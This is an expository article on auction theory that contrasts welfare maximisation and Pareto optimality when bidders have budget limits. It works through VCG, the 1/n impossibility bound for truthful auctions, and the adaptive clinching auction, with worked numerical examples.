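# Welfare maximisation versus Pareto optimality as the efficiency goal in auctions with budget limits

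## Auctions, budgets and the two meanings of efficiency

An auction sells goods by using bids to determine who receives what and how much each bidder pays. Auction theory is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desirable outcome. Besides revenue for the seller, designers most often want efficiency, which has two standard definitions. The first is that the allocation maximises social welfare, the sum of the values that bidders place on what they receive. The second is that the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other feasible outcome makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The same outcomes are efficient under both definitions as long as every bidder can pay any sum, but not once bidders have budgets.

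Budgets are common where large sums change hands. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, point out that Google asks advertisers for a budget before asking for bids or keywords. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, give government bonds, carbon emission allowances and radio spectrum as further examples. Maskin (2000), in *Auctions, development, and privatization*, considers privatisation, where the entrepreneur with the best plan for a state asset may be unable to raise what it is worth to her, especially in a developing economy where credit markets work badly.

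### The model

A seller has $m$ identical units for sale, or a single good that she can divide as finely as she likes. There are $n$ bidders. Bidder $i$ has a value $v_i$ for each unit (or for the whole of the divisible good) and a budget $b_i$. If she receives a quantity $x_i$ and pays $p_i$, her utility is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} v_i x_i - p_i & \text{if } p_i \le b_i,\\ -\infty & \text{if } p_i > b_i.\end{cases}$$

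*Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) uses this formulation. The minus infinity makes the budget "hard" because no value, however large, compensates a bidder for a payment above her limit. Any outcome that charges her more is therefore infeasible. Her value and her budget are separate, so a collector can value a painting at a million dollars without having that much money.

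Hard budgets are a simplification. *Clinching Auctions Beyond Hard Budget Constraints* (Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2014) observes that real advertising systems also let bidders set subtler limits, such as a cap on average spending. Kroll and colleagues require only that a bidder's expected payment stay within her budget. Hard budgets are still the usual starting point, and the basic conflict already appears with them.

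Without a budget limit, utility is value minus payment, which economists call quasi-linear preferences. A unit of money counts the same for everybody, however much they have already paid, so a payment transfers utility one for one from one party to another.

The auctioneer does not know the bidders' values and has to ask for them. Budgets may be public, meaning she knows them, or private, meaning she has to ask for them too. An auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no bidder can gain by misreporting her type (her value, and her budget if it is private), whatever the others report. Some economists, including Maskin, use a weaker Bayesian requirement, under which truthful reporting need only be best on average, given what a bidder believes about the others and assuming they report truthfully too.

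The auction must also satisfy two other conditions. Individual rationality means that no bidder is worse off than if she had not taken part, so $p_i \le v_i x_i$ for every $i$. No positive transfers means that the auctioneer does not pay bidders more in total than she collects from them, so $\sum_i p_i \ge 0$. A stronger version forbids her to pay any single bidder, so $p_i \ge 0$ for every $i$.

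Social welfare is $\sum_i v_i x_i$, which includes neither payments nor budgets. Pareto optimality, by contrast, is a property of the allocation and payments together. An outcome $(x, p)$ is Pareto optimal if there is no other feasible outcome $(x', p')$ with $u'_i \ge u_i$ for every bidder and $\sum_i p'_i \ge \sum_i p_i$ for the auctioneer, with at least one inequality strict. The definition must include the auctioneer's revenue. Otherwise, returning that money to the bidders would always be an improvement, and no auction that raised money could be Pareto optimal.

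### Why the definitions agree when money is no object

Suppose there are no budgets, and add up everyone's utility, including the auctioneer's revenue:

$$\sum_i (v_i x_i - p_i) + \sum_i p_i = \sum_i v_i x_i.$$

When the utilities of all the bidders and the seller are added together, the payments cancel, leaving social welfare. A change that helps someone and hurts nobody must raise this total, so no such change exists when welfare is at its maximum. Every welfare-maximising outcome is therefore Pareto optimal.

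If an outcome does not maximise welfare, either some of the good is unsold or some bidder $i$ holds part of it while another bidder $j$ has a higher value. In the first case, the auctioneer can give the unsold part to anyone who values it. In the second, $i$ can pass a small share $\varepsilon$ to $j$ at a price of $\varepsilon v_i$, so that $i$'s payment to the auctioneer falls by that amount and $j$'s rises by it. Bidder $i$ is then as well off as before, revenue is unchanged, and $j$ gains $\varepsilon (v_j - v_i) > 0$. In both cases, the original outcome was not Pareto optimal. Without budgets, then, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are exactly those that maximise welfare.

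The argument depends on the weak rule on transfers, which allows $i$'s net payment to drop below zero when she gives up her share. The strong rule forbids this, and Dobzinski and colleagues show the problem that results. Suppose an auction gives a single item to bidder 1 for free whenever she places any value on it. If bidder 2 values the item more, both would be better off if bidder 2 took it and compensated bidder 1. The wasteful outcome still counts as Pareto optimal under the strong rule, because nobody may pay bidder 1, but not under the weak rule.

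The imagined resale does not mean that real resale would repair a bad allocation. In Maskin's example, a buyer has won an asset worth 1 to her and knows only that the other buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Her most profitable asking price is 1.5. If the other buyer's value is between 1 and 1.5, he refuses, although the asset is worth more to him than to her. The sale therefore fails in half of the cases where it would have been an improvement. In a large market the seller could be almost sure of finding a buyer, but with a few bidders the auction itself has to get the allocation right.

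### Where the argument breaks

With budgets, the trade between $i$ and $j$ also requires $j$ to have enough money left, i.e. $p_j + \varepsilon v_i \le b_j$. If she has already spent her whole budget, she cannot buy any share, however small, even though she would gain from the trade.

Dobzinski and colleagues turn this into an exact test. For a divisible good, an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if the auctioneer has sold all of it and, whenever a bidder holds some, every bidder with a higher value has spent her entire budget. For indivisible units, the test differs only in that the higher-value bidder may have money left, provided it is less than the holder's value for one unit.

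When bidders have budget limits, a Pareto-optimal outcome need not maximise social welfare. Suppose bidder A values the whole of a divisible good at 10, bidder B values it at 4, and each has a budget of 1. If each gets half and pays 1, social welfare is 5 + 2 = 7, against a maximum of 10. Without budget limits, A would buy B's half for 2, its value to B, and gain 3. But A would then pay 3 in total, which she cannot afford, so the equal split is Pareto optimal. Giving everything to A for a payment of 1, with B paying nothing, is also Pareto optimal. A prefers this second outcome, but B loses her utility of 1 and the auctioneer's revenue falls from 2 to 1, and A has no money left to compensate either of them.

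With budget limits, an outcome that maximises welfare is still Pareto optimal, because payments cancel in the sum of utilities. But other outcomes can now be Pareto optimal too, and some of these can have very low total value. Dobzinski and colleagues note that if all budgets are zero, any assignment that hands out every item is Pareto optimal. A good worth 100 to one bidder and 1 to another could then go to either bidder, and both outcomes would be Pareto optimal.

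Welfare maximisation and Pareto optimality are equivalent, as they are without budget limits, when each bidder's budget is at least her value for the whole supply. Individual rationality then keeps her payments low enough that she can always afford a trade that would raise welfare. The equivalence can fail when values exceed budgets.

### The second-price auction and its generalisation

Total value could become the standard goal because some auctions maximise it when bidders have no budget limits. Without money, truthful collective choice is nearly impossible. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: when there are three or more possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, dictatorship is the only rule that is immune to strategic voting and leaves every outcome possible. Payments offer a way out because they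 can make it costly for people to exaggerate.

The simplest case is the second-price auction, which Vickrey analysed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. If she bids below her value, she may lose the item at a price she would have been willing to pay. If she bids above it, she adds only wins at prices higher than her value. She can therefore do no better than bid her value, whatever the others bid. If everyone does this, the item goes to the person who values it most. Vickrey described this result as Pareto optimal, counting the seller among those whom no reallocation may hurt.

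The same idea extends to many units. A bidder who wins two units pays the two highest losing bids of her rivals, so if those are 12 and 11 she pays 23. Later work by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves led to a version for any collection of goods, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG mechanism. Each bidder reports her value $\hat v_i$ for every bundle she might receive, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation $x^*$ that maximises the sum of reported values. Bidder $i$ then pays

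$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x_j) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*_j),$$

which is the value that the others lose because she is there. Subtract this from her true value and her utility becomes

$$v_i(x^*_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*_j) - \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x_j).$$

Her report does not affect the last term. The other terms add up to her true value plus the others' reported values, which is the sum the auctioneer maximises if she tells the truth. Ausubel and Milgrom give this proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, VCG is the only truthful and always efficient mechanism in which losing bidders neither pay nor receive money.

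VCG maximises total value without the auctioneer having to know how values are distributed. No other economic objective is this easy to achieve. For profit, as the textbook chapter *Optimal Mechanisms* explains, no single mechanism is best, because whichever one the seller picks, a different one would earn more under some distribution of preferences. Because welfare maximisation and Pareto optimality coincided, nobody had to decide which of them "efficiency" meant.

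Welfare maximisation and Pareto optimality coincide under quasi-linear utility, but they can differ when buyers have budget limits. Suppose two buyers compete in a second-price auction. The first has a value of 10 and a budget of 1, and the second has a value of 5 and a budget of 2. Neither can risk bidding above her budget, so they bid 1 and 2, and the buyer with the lower value wins. Maskin uses an example of this kind to show that the auction no longer maximises welfare. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because the losing buyer can offer only 1 for an item the winner values at 5.

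In multi-unit VCG auctions, even truthfulness can fail when a bidder has a budget limit, including when she can afford what VCG would charge her. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, bidder A values one spectrum licence at 1 billion dollars and a pair at 2 billion, but her budget stops her from bidding more than 1.2 billion for anything. Bidder B wants one licence and values it at 800 million. Bidder C also wants one, and values it at either nothing or 1.1 billion. With honest bids, A would pay 800 million in either case, which she can afford. But because she cannot bid her full value for the pair, she has to distort her bid for a single licence as well. If C bids zero, A should bid less than 400 million for one licence, so that the auctioneer gives her both. If C bids 1.1 billion, she should bid more than 800 million, so that she gets one. Her best bid depends on C's, so she has no dominant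 strategy.

A designer could get round budgets by paying the losers instead of charging the winner. If a single item is worth 10 to the winner, the auctioneer gives the winner the item for free and pays every loser 10. This is also a truthful VCG mechanism, and no bidder needs any money. The rule against positive transfers is meant to exclude such mechanisms, because the auctioneer makes all the payments.

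### Three responses

Once that option is ruled out, no truthful auction with $n$ bidders can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the maximum social welfare, even if the auctioneer knows every budget. Economists and computer scientists have responded in three ways.

- Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan settle for Pareto optimality, which they achieve for public budgets by adapting the "clinching" auction that Ausubel introduced in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*.
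- Maskin, and later Che, Gale and Kim (2013), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, keep total value as the goal and look for the mechanism that secures as much of it as incentives and budgets allow.
- Dobzinski and Paes Leme change what the auctioneer adds up, counting each bidder's value only as far as her budget reaches, a measure they call liquid welfare and one that Kroll and colleagues now describe as the standard benchmark.

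## Why no truthful auction can maximise welfare under budgets

In a second-price auction, the bidder with the highest value can lose to a rival with a larger budget. Maskin points out that this happens with any two buyers whose budgets and values satisfy $b_1 < b_2 < v_2 < v_1$. The highest-value bidder can also lose when budgets are equal. In Maskin's example, two buyers each have a budget of 1/4 and a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both values exceed 1/4, both buyers bid 1/4, and chance decides who gets the asset. Always giving the asset to the buyer with the higher value would yield an expected welfare of 512/768. The second-price auction yields 458/768, about 11 per cent less.

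Maskin's constrained-efficient auction recovers part of this loss, but he uses an extreme case to show that no auction can always recover all of it. If every budget is zero, nobody can pay anything, so buyers can exaggerate for free and will send whatever bid is most likely to win. The auctioneer then can't learn from the bids who values the asset most.

This argument depends on everyone wanting the same thing. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (Chawla, Malec and Malekian, 2011) considers two bidders who each want only one of two different items. The auctioneer asks both bidders which item they prefer. If they name different items, each gets their favourite. If they name the same item, the auctioneer ignores their answers and chooses the assignment that looks best given what she knows about the distribution of values. Neither bidder gains by lying, and if the values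 are independent draws from the same distribution, the auctioneer secures at least 3/4 of the maximum welfare without payments. With identical units or one divisible good, however, every bidder wants more, so the auctioneer learns nothing by asking for rankings.

Even when all budgets are zero, the auctioneer can maximise welfare by giving the whole good to the bidder with the highest value and charging nothing. Dobzinski and colleagues note that this outcome is also Pareto optimal, so an auctioneer who knew the values could satisfy both definitions of efficiency at once. But she has to ask the bidders for their values, and if she announces that the good will go free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone will report an enormous one.

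### What a small budget lets a bidder reveal

A bidder with some money can reveal more about their value than a bidder with none. For a single item, the auctioneer can run a second-price auction on the smaller of each bidder's value and budget. Dobzinski and Paes Leme note that this auction is truthful, but it treats a bidder with a value of 1,000 and a budget of 1 the same as a bidder whose value and budget are both 1.

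The auctioneer can sometimes tell such bidders apart by selling chances of winning. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, each of 100 bidders has a budget of 1 and a value that is 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 1. An auction that counts values only up to the budget treats all the bidders alike, and its expected welfare is about 2. Suppose instead that the auctioneer approaches the bidders in turn until the item is gone, offering each a choice between a free 1-in-100 chance of getting it and buying it for 1. A bidder with a value of 100 buys, while one with a value of 1 takes the free chance because she would gain nothing by buying. Expected welfare is then about 44, compared with about 64 if the auctioneer knew every value.

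This works because the price is as high as the item's value to the low-value bidders. If their value were 10, they would want to buy too, and the auctioneer could not deter them by raising the price, because the high-value bidders also have only 1 to spend. To keep the low-value bidders from buying, she would have to make the free chance at least 90 per cent, and the first one she approached would then almost certainly take the item. As values rise relative to budgets, the auctioneer must treat different values more and more alike to keep the auction truthful.

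### The proof that 1/n is the limit

Dobzinski and Paes Leme state this as a theorem, which they describe as folklore, meaning that researchers commonly know it but it has no clear original source. In the theorem's setting, $n$ bidders compete for one divisible good, and each has a budget of 1, which the auctioneer knows. Welfare is highest when the bidder with the highest value gets the whole good, so the maximum welfare equals that value. An auction has an approximation ratio of $\alpha$ if it achieves at least $1/\alpha$ of this maximum whatever the bidders' values are. The theorem is that no truthful and individually rational auction has a ratio below $n$.

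Fix the other bidders' values, let $M$ be the highest of them, and suppose bidder $i$ has an enormous value $V$. The others can contribute at most $M$ to welfare between them, so the guarantee requires

$$V x_i(V) + M \ge \frac{V}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x_i(V) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - \frac{M}{V}.$$

As $V$ grows, the last term vanishes, so in the limit a bidder with an enormous value must get at least $1/\alpha$ of the good.

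Now suppose bidder $i$'s value $v_i$ is merely large. She could pretend that it is enormous. She would then pay at most 1, her whole budget, and by telling the truth she pays at least 0, so the lie costs her at most 1 extra. In a truthful auction she must not gain from it, so

$$v_i x_i(v_i) \ge v_i x_i(V) - 1, \qquad\text{and in the limit}\qquad x_i(v_i) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{v_i}.$$

This is true of every bidder, and their shares cannot add up to more than the whole good:

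$$1 \ge \sum_i x_i \ge \frac{n}{\alpha} - \sum_i \frac{1}{v_i}.$$

If all the values are very large, the last sum is close to zero, so $\alpha$ must be at least $n$. With zero budgets the lie costs nothing, so the terms in $1/v_i$ disappear and the same steps prove the bound directly.

For two bidders with values of 100, the inequality is $1 \ge 2/\alpha - 0.02$, so $\alpha \ge 1.96$ and the auction can guarantee at most 51 per cent of the maximum welfare. When both values are 100, any complete division of the good gives the maximum welfare, but one of the bidders, say bidder 1, gets no more than half. Suppose her value were a million instead. If the auction then gave her more than 0.51 of the good, she would benefit from claiming a value of a million when her true value was 100, because she would gain more than 1 in value and pay at most 1 extra. The auction therefore has to limit her to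 0.51 even when her value is a million, and welfare is then at most about 510,000 of a possible million.

A free lottery achieves the ratio of $n$. If the auctioneer gives the good to a random bidder, expected welfare is the average of the values, which is at least $1/n$ of the highest. Bidders have no reason to lie, because the auctioneer ignores their bids. No truthful auction can therefore offer a better worst-case guarantee than this lottery.

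The theorem also covers a single indivisible item if a bidder's share is read as her probability of winning. Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues use the same reading in *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) to turn an auction for a divisible good into one for indivisible units. *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2014) stresses that the bound holds even when values are linear and budgets are public. An auction designed for a broader class of bidders must handle these cases too, so it cannot guarantee more.

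Some later papers, including those of Chawla and Bhattacharya, credit the impossibility to *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, by Borgs, Chayes and colleagues. That paper's main impossibility result is slightly different. Under standard assumptions, no non-trivial truthful auction allocates every unit when bidders' values and budgets are both private.

### What the theorem assumes

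Values must be able to exceed budgets many times over. Suppose every budget is $B$ and the auctioneer knows that no value exceeds $H$. Repeating the proof with $\sqrt{BH}$ as the large value and $H$ as the enormous one shows that no auction can guarantee more than a fraction

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{B}{H}}$$

of the maximum welfare. With two bidders and values of up to 10,000 times the budget, the limit is 52 per cent. If values can reach only 100 times the budget, it is 70 per cent, although an auction may not be able to achieve that much. If values never exceed budgets, the ordinary VCG mechanism achieves the full maximum.

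The theorem is also about the worst case. In any truthful auction, welfare falls to about $1/n$ of the maximum or lower for some values, but those values may be rare. With 100 bidders the worst-case limit is 1 per cent, yet the auction that sells chances achieves over two-thirds of the maximum on average in the example above. It can do so because the auctioneer knows the distribution of values and can choose the free chance and the price to suit it.

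The proof uses truthfulness in the strong sense, since it compares two reports by one bidder while the others' reports stay the same. It does not directly apply to auctions that are truthful only in the Bayesian sense, or not truthful at all. But weakening the requirement does not make full efficiency possible in general, because Maskin's zero-budget argument still applies. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, study the equilibria of simple auctions that need not be truthful, and also conclude that maximising welfare under budgets is "not an achievable goal", because a bidder with little money cannot compete effectively for the goods she values most.

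The impossibility also depends on the budget being a firm cap on payment. Some bidders face other constraints, such as being unable to risk a loss, or to bid above their true value because the seller verifies bids. In *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study a large family of constraints that do not cap payments and that restrict high-value buyers no more than low-value ones. Much of standard auction theory fails under these constraints, and an auction can be truthful even if a higher bid wins fewer units, but the classical auctions remain optimal for maximising either welfare or revenue. For example, a bidder who cannot risk a loss can still bid her value in a second-price auction, because she never pays more than that, whereas a bidder with a budget below her value could face a price she cannot pay.

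### Paying the losers

The proof also assumes that no bidder receives money, which rules out the version of VCG that pays the losers instead of charging the winner. That version and the usual one both follow from a general formula, given in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024), in which bidder $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*_j) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

Here $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports, since bidder $i$ cannot influence it. The usual version sets $h_i$ to the highest total value the others could get without bidder $i$, and the version that pays losers sets it to zero.

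Any truthful auction that always gives a single item to the bidder with the highest value must pay losing bidders when values exceed budgets. Suppose the highest value among bidder $i$'s rivals is $M$. Bidder $i$ must win if her value is just above $M$ and lose if it is just below, so she must pay exactly $M$ more when she wins than when she loses. She can pay at most her budget $B$, so if $M$ is larger than $B$, the auctioneer must pay her at least $M - B$ when she loses. With values of 100 and 80 and budgets of 1, the loser must receive at least 99 and the winner can pay at most 1, so the auctioneer loses at least 98 on the sale.

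Letting bidders subsidise one another does not remove the lower bound of $n$. Suppose each of the $n$ bidders has a budget of 1 and the auctioneer may pass money between them but may not add any. No bidder can then receive more than $n - 1$, so pretending to have an enormous value costs her at most $n$ instead of 1. That is still negligible if her true value is large enough, so the bound still holds. A fixed outside subsidy would fail for the same reason. To beat the bound, the auctioneer needs outside money that grows with the bidders' values.

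Maskin gives practical reasons for ruling out payments to buyers. They could attract people who take part only to collect the money. They could also be expensive, particularly in developing countries, where raising public funds tends to do more economic damage. He considers letting the winner pay later out of her profits, but the auctioneer would have to observe those profits and enforce the payment, and the winner might have less incentive to earn them. Later authors usually assume the restriction from the start. For example, *Strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with hard budget constraints* (Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki, 2025) includes "no subsidy for losers" among its basic requirements, alongside individual rationality and truthfulness.

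With that workaround ruled out, many authors have given up on maximising welfare. Bhattacharya and colleagues focus on Pareto optimality because of the impossibility, and Chawla and colleagues report that worst-case research had abandoned high social welfare for weaker goals. Kroll and colleagues go further, saying that social welfare is no longer an appropriate benchmark when values exceed budgets. The theorem alone does not justify that conclusion, because it limits what an auctioneer can achieve when she has to ask bidders for their values but does not show that some other outcome would be better than the one with the highest total value.

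## The case for Pareto optimality

Dobzinski and colleagues give a reason for abandoning total value as the goal that does not depend on the impossibility theorem. Without budgets, every bidder may want the good for herself, but whoever values it most can compensate the others, so all would agree to move from any other allocation to the efficient one, in which she gets it. With budgets, she may be unable to afford the compensation, just as bidder A, in the earlier example with values of 10 and 4, could not pay bidder B to give up her half. Bidders then prefer different allocations, and no payment resolves the disagreement.

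Dobzinski and colleagues therefore require only that there be no other outcome to which everyone, including the auctioneer, would agree to move, which they call a "weak efficiency requirement". In the slides for a talk on the paper, they write more bluntly that maximising social welfare "does not make sense" under budgets, and ask what an auctioneer is supposed to do with a bidder who has a large value and a small budget. Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues (2010) take the same view in *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets*, calling efficiency "ill defined" in this setting and Pareto optimality the next best thing.

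Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2012), in *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope*, also adopt Pareto optimality, but because no truthful auction can maximise welfare. On that view, total value is still a sensible goal and Pareto optimality is a fallback, whereas Dobzinski and colleagues don't consider total value a sensible goal to begin with.

The stronger view is open to doubt. Total value is just a sum of values, so it is as easy to define with budgets as without them. Budgets remove the guarantee that the bidders could all agree to move to the outcome with the highest total. The argument therefore shows that unanimous consent no longer singles out total value as the goal, but someone who cared about total value for another reason could accept the argument and still want to maximise it.

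Pareto optimality can diverge from welfare maximisation only when some bidder has spent her whole budget. Goel and colleagues observe that if no bidder has done so, a Pareto optimal outcome also maximises total value.

### The no-resale test

Checking an outcome against every possible alternative would be hopeless, so Dobzinski and colleagues rely on their test of unsold goods and unspent budgets, which amounts to asking whether any bidder could resell what she received at a profit. For a divisible good, an outcome $(x, p)$ passes the test if

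$$\sum_i x_i = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_j = b_j \ \text{ whenever } x_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > v_i.$$

An outcome that fails the test is clearly not Pareto optimal, because a simple gift or trade would improve it. It is less obvious that every outcome that passes is Pareto optimal, because the test covers only pairs of bidders and an improvement might require a rearrangement among all of them.

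A compact version of their proof treats one bidder's value as a price. Let $k$ be the lowest-value bidder who holds any of the good, and suppose some other outcome $(x', p')$ leaves nobody worse off. No bidder will pay more than her value for what she gains, or accept less than her value for what she gives up, so $p'_i - p_i \le v_i(x'_i - x_i)$. If the original outcome passes the test, the same inequality is true with $v_k$ in place of $v_i$:

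$$p'_i - p_i \le v_k (x'_i - x_i).$$

Bidders with values below $v_k$ hold nothing, so their quantities can only rise, and they will pay less than $v_k$ per extra unit. Bidders with values above $v_k$ have no money left to pay for a larger share, and they want more than $v_k$ per unit to accept a smaller one. Summing these inequalities shows that revenue changes by at most $v_k(\sum_i x'_i - 1)$, which is never positive, so revenue cannot rise. It stays the same only if all the inequalities are equalities, in which case no bidder gains either.

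For indivisible units, the condition on higher-value bidders becomes $b_j - p_j < v_i$, meaning that $j$'s remaining budget is less than $i$'s value for a unit. If $i$ values a unit at 4 and $j$ values it at 10 but has only 3 left to spend, they cannot trade because $j$ cannot pay the 4 that $i$ would need. With a divisible good, $j$ could buy three quarters of the unit for 3.

Checking pairs is enough only because the units are identical. Fiat and colleagues study items that differ, where each bidder wants only some of them. Suppose bidder 1 holds an advertising slot for the search term "gold", which she values at 2. Bidder 2 has spent her budget, holds the slot for "silver" and values either slot at 5. Bidder 3 wants only "silver", values it at 4 and has 2 left. No two of them can trade, but all three can together. Bidder 1 gives "gold" to bidder 2, bidder 2 gives "silver" to bidder 3,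 and bidder 3 pays 2 to bidder 1. Bidder 3 gains and the others lose nothing. The test must therefore include such chains, which Fiat and colleagues call trading paths. They also report that the simpler test for identical units was wrong in the 2008 conference version of the paper by Dobzinski and colleagues. The 2012 journal version corrected it.

*Pareto Efficient Auctions with Interest Rates* (Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2016) extends the test to bidders who can borrow. In the equal split from the example with values of 10 and 4, each bidder has paid her whole budget of 1. If A can borrow, she can offer B 4 per unit for some of B's share. At an interest rate of 100 per cent, this costs A 8 per unit, which is less than her value of 10, so both would accept the trade and the equal split is not Pareto optimal. Above 150 per cent, the trade would cost A more than the good is worth to her,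 so the equal split is Pareto optimal. A hard budget is equivalent to an infinite interest rate. As the rate falls towards zero, Pareto optimality becomes welfare maximisation.

### Which trades count

The test also depends on the weak rule against positive transfers. Under the strong rule, giving an item to a low-value bidder for free would count as Pareto optimal, because nobody could pay her to give it up.

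Dobzinski and colleagues therefore compare outcomes under the weak rule, which excludes no genuine improvement because an improvement cannot reduce revenue and so cannot turn it negative. Their auction never pays bidders, so it also obeys the strong rule. Bhattacharya and colleagues impose the strong rule on the auction's payments but define Pareto optimality by the no-resale test, under which a gift to a low-value bidder still fails.

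In this comparison, Pareto optimality can rule out an auction that worst-case welfare does not. Roughgarden (2013) notes that truthfulness alone is no great achievement, since the free lottery is also truthful. When budgets are equal and public, no truthful auction has a better worst-case welfare guarantee than the lottery. But whenever the lottery gives a good to a low-value bidder while a higher-value bidder still has her whole budget, the two would want to trade, so the lottery fails the no-resale test. An auctioneer who insists on Pareto optimality therefore has to take the bids into account.

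### Why a single price is not enough

An obvious way to pass the test is to raise the price until demand no longer exceeds supply, then sell to everyone at that price. If the good is divisible, bidders who value it above the price spend their whole budgets, and those who value it below the price get none.

When values are high enough relative to budgets, this works. If every bidder wants to spend all she has, the market-clearing price equals the sum of the budgets, and each bidder gets a share proportional to her own. Dobzinski and colleagues call this the proportional share auction. The allocation does not depend on values at all, so a bidder cannot gain by lying about hers. Nor can she gain by claiming a smaller budget, provided that

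$$v_i \ge \frac{\sum_j b_j}{1 - \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

For two bidders with budgets of 1 each, this means that both value the good at 4 or more. Each then gets half of the good and pays 1, even if one values it at 4 and the other at 4 million.

At lower values, a single price gives bidders a reason to ask for less than they want. Roughgarden gives an example with two units. Bidder 1 values each at 6 and has no budget limit, while bidder 2 values each at 5 and has a budget of 5. If both are honest, the price climbs to 5, where bidder 2 drops out, and bidder 1 buys both units for a gain of 2. If bidder 1 instead claims a value of 3, the price stops at 3, because by then bidder 2 can afford only one unit. Each buys one unit for 3, and bidder 1's gain rises to 3 because giving up one unit lowers the price of the one she keeps.

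### The clinching auction

Ausubel's clinching auction removes this temptation by selling units at different prices as the auction proceeds. A bidder "clinches" a unit as soon as her rivals no longer want enough to use up the supply, and she pays the price at that moment, which her later bids cannot change.

In the example, bidder 2 can afford only one of the two units once the price passes 2.5, so bidder 1 clinches one unit at 2.5. At 5, bidder 2 drops out and bidder 1 clinches the second unit, for a total gain of 4.5. If bidder 1 claimed a value of 3, she would get only the first unit and gain 3.5. Roughgarden's notes give the second unit to bidder 2, but that outcome would fail the no-resale test because bidder 1 still wants the unit at 5 and can afford it.

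Dobzinski and colleagues adapt the auction to budgets by letting demand depend on the money a bidder has left. Write $B_i$ for bidder $i$'s remaining budget and $q$ for the number of unsold units. At price $p$ she demands

$$D_i(p) = \begin{cases} \lfloor B_i / p \rfloor & \text{if } p < v_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is as many whole units as she can afford, as long as the price is below her value. The auctioneer starts with a price of zero and proceeds as follows.

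1. She raises the price as long as total demand exceeds $q$ and nobody can clinch.
2. If bidder $i$'s rivals together demand fewer than $q$ units, she sells bidder $i$ the difference, $q - \sum_{j \ne i} D_j(p)$, at the current price. She then updates $q$, $B_i$ and the demands before going on.
3. When total demand no longer exceeds $q$, she sells every bidder what she demands at the current price. Any units left over go first to bidders who can only just afford one, and then to bidders whose value equals the price.

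In the first two steps, the auctioneer measures demand just above the current price. A bidder with a budget of 1 can buy two units at exactly 0.5 but only one at a slightly higher price, so the auctioneer counts her demand at 0.5 as one unit.

In Ausubel's original auction, a bidder's demand at each price is fixed from the start. When bidders have budgets, each purchase leaves the buyer with less money and so reduces what she can demand later. Supply and demand therefore both change as units sell.

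Dobzinski and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three units and three bidders. Bidders 1 and 2 have budgets of 1 and 1.9, and values so high that only their budgets limit them. Bidder 3 has a budget of 1 and a value of 1.

| Price | Unsold units | Demand of bidders 1, 2 and 3 just above the price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 3 | At least 2, 3 and 2 | No sale |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1, 3 and 1 | Bidder 2 clinches one unit for 0.5 |
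| 0.7 | 2 | 1, 1 and 1 | No sale |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 1 and 0 | Bidders 2 and 1 buy one unit each for 1 |

Once the price reaches 0.5, bidders 1 and 3 can afford only one unit each. Together they want two of the three units, so bidder 2 clinches the third. She has 1.4 left, enough for two more units at that price. When the price reaches 0.7, she can afford only one more, but two units remain and any two bidders still want two between them, so nobody can clinch.

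When the price reaches 1, it equals both bidder 3's value and bidder 1's budget. Bidder 2 would still want a unit at a higher price, so she gets one. Bidder 1 can just afford the last unit, and she gets it ahead of bidder 3, who would gain nothing from buying at a price equal to her value. Bidder 2 ends up with two units for 1.5, bidder 1 has one unit for 1, and bidder 3 has none.

The order in the last step matters. If the auctioneer gave bidder 3 one of the final two units, bidder 1 or bidder 2 would get neither and still have at least 1 to spend. That bidder could then buy the unit from bidder 3 at a profit.

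A second example, from the talk slides of Dobzinski and colleagues, has three units and two bidders. Bidder 1 has a value of 5 and a budget of 1, and bidder 2 has a value of 3 and a budget of 7/6.

- At 1/3, bidder 1 can no longer afford all three units, so bidder 2 clinches one and has 5/6 left.
- At 5/12, bidder 2 can no longer afford both remaining units, so bidder 1 clinches one and has 7/12 left.
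- At 7/12, bidder 1 can no longer afford the last unit, so bidder 2 clinches it.

Bidder 2 gets two units although she values them less. Total value is 11, compared with 15 if bidder 1 got every unit. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because bidder 1 has only 7/12 left and bidder 2 would not sell a unit for less than 3.

### Why bidders tell the truth

When budgets are public, a bidder's reported value affects only the point at which she leaves the auction. Until then, her demand depends on the price and her remaining budget, which the auctioneer calculates without asking her.

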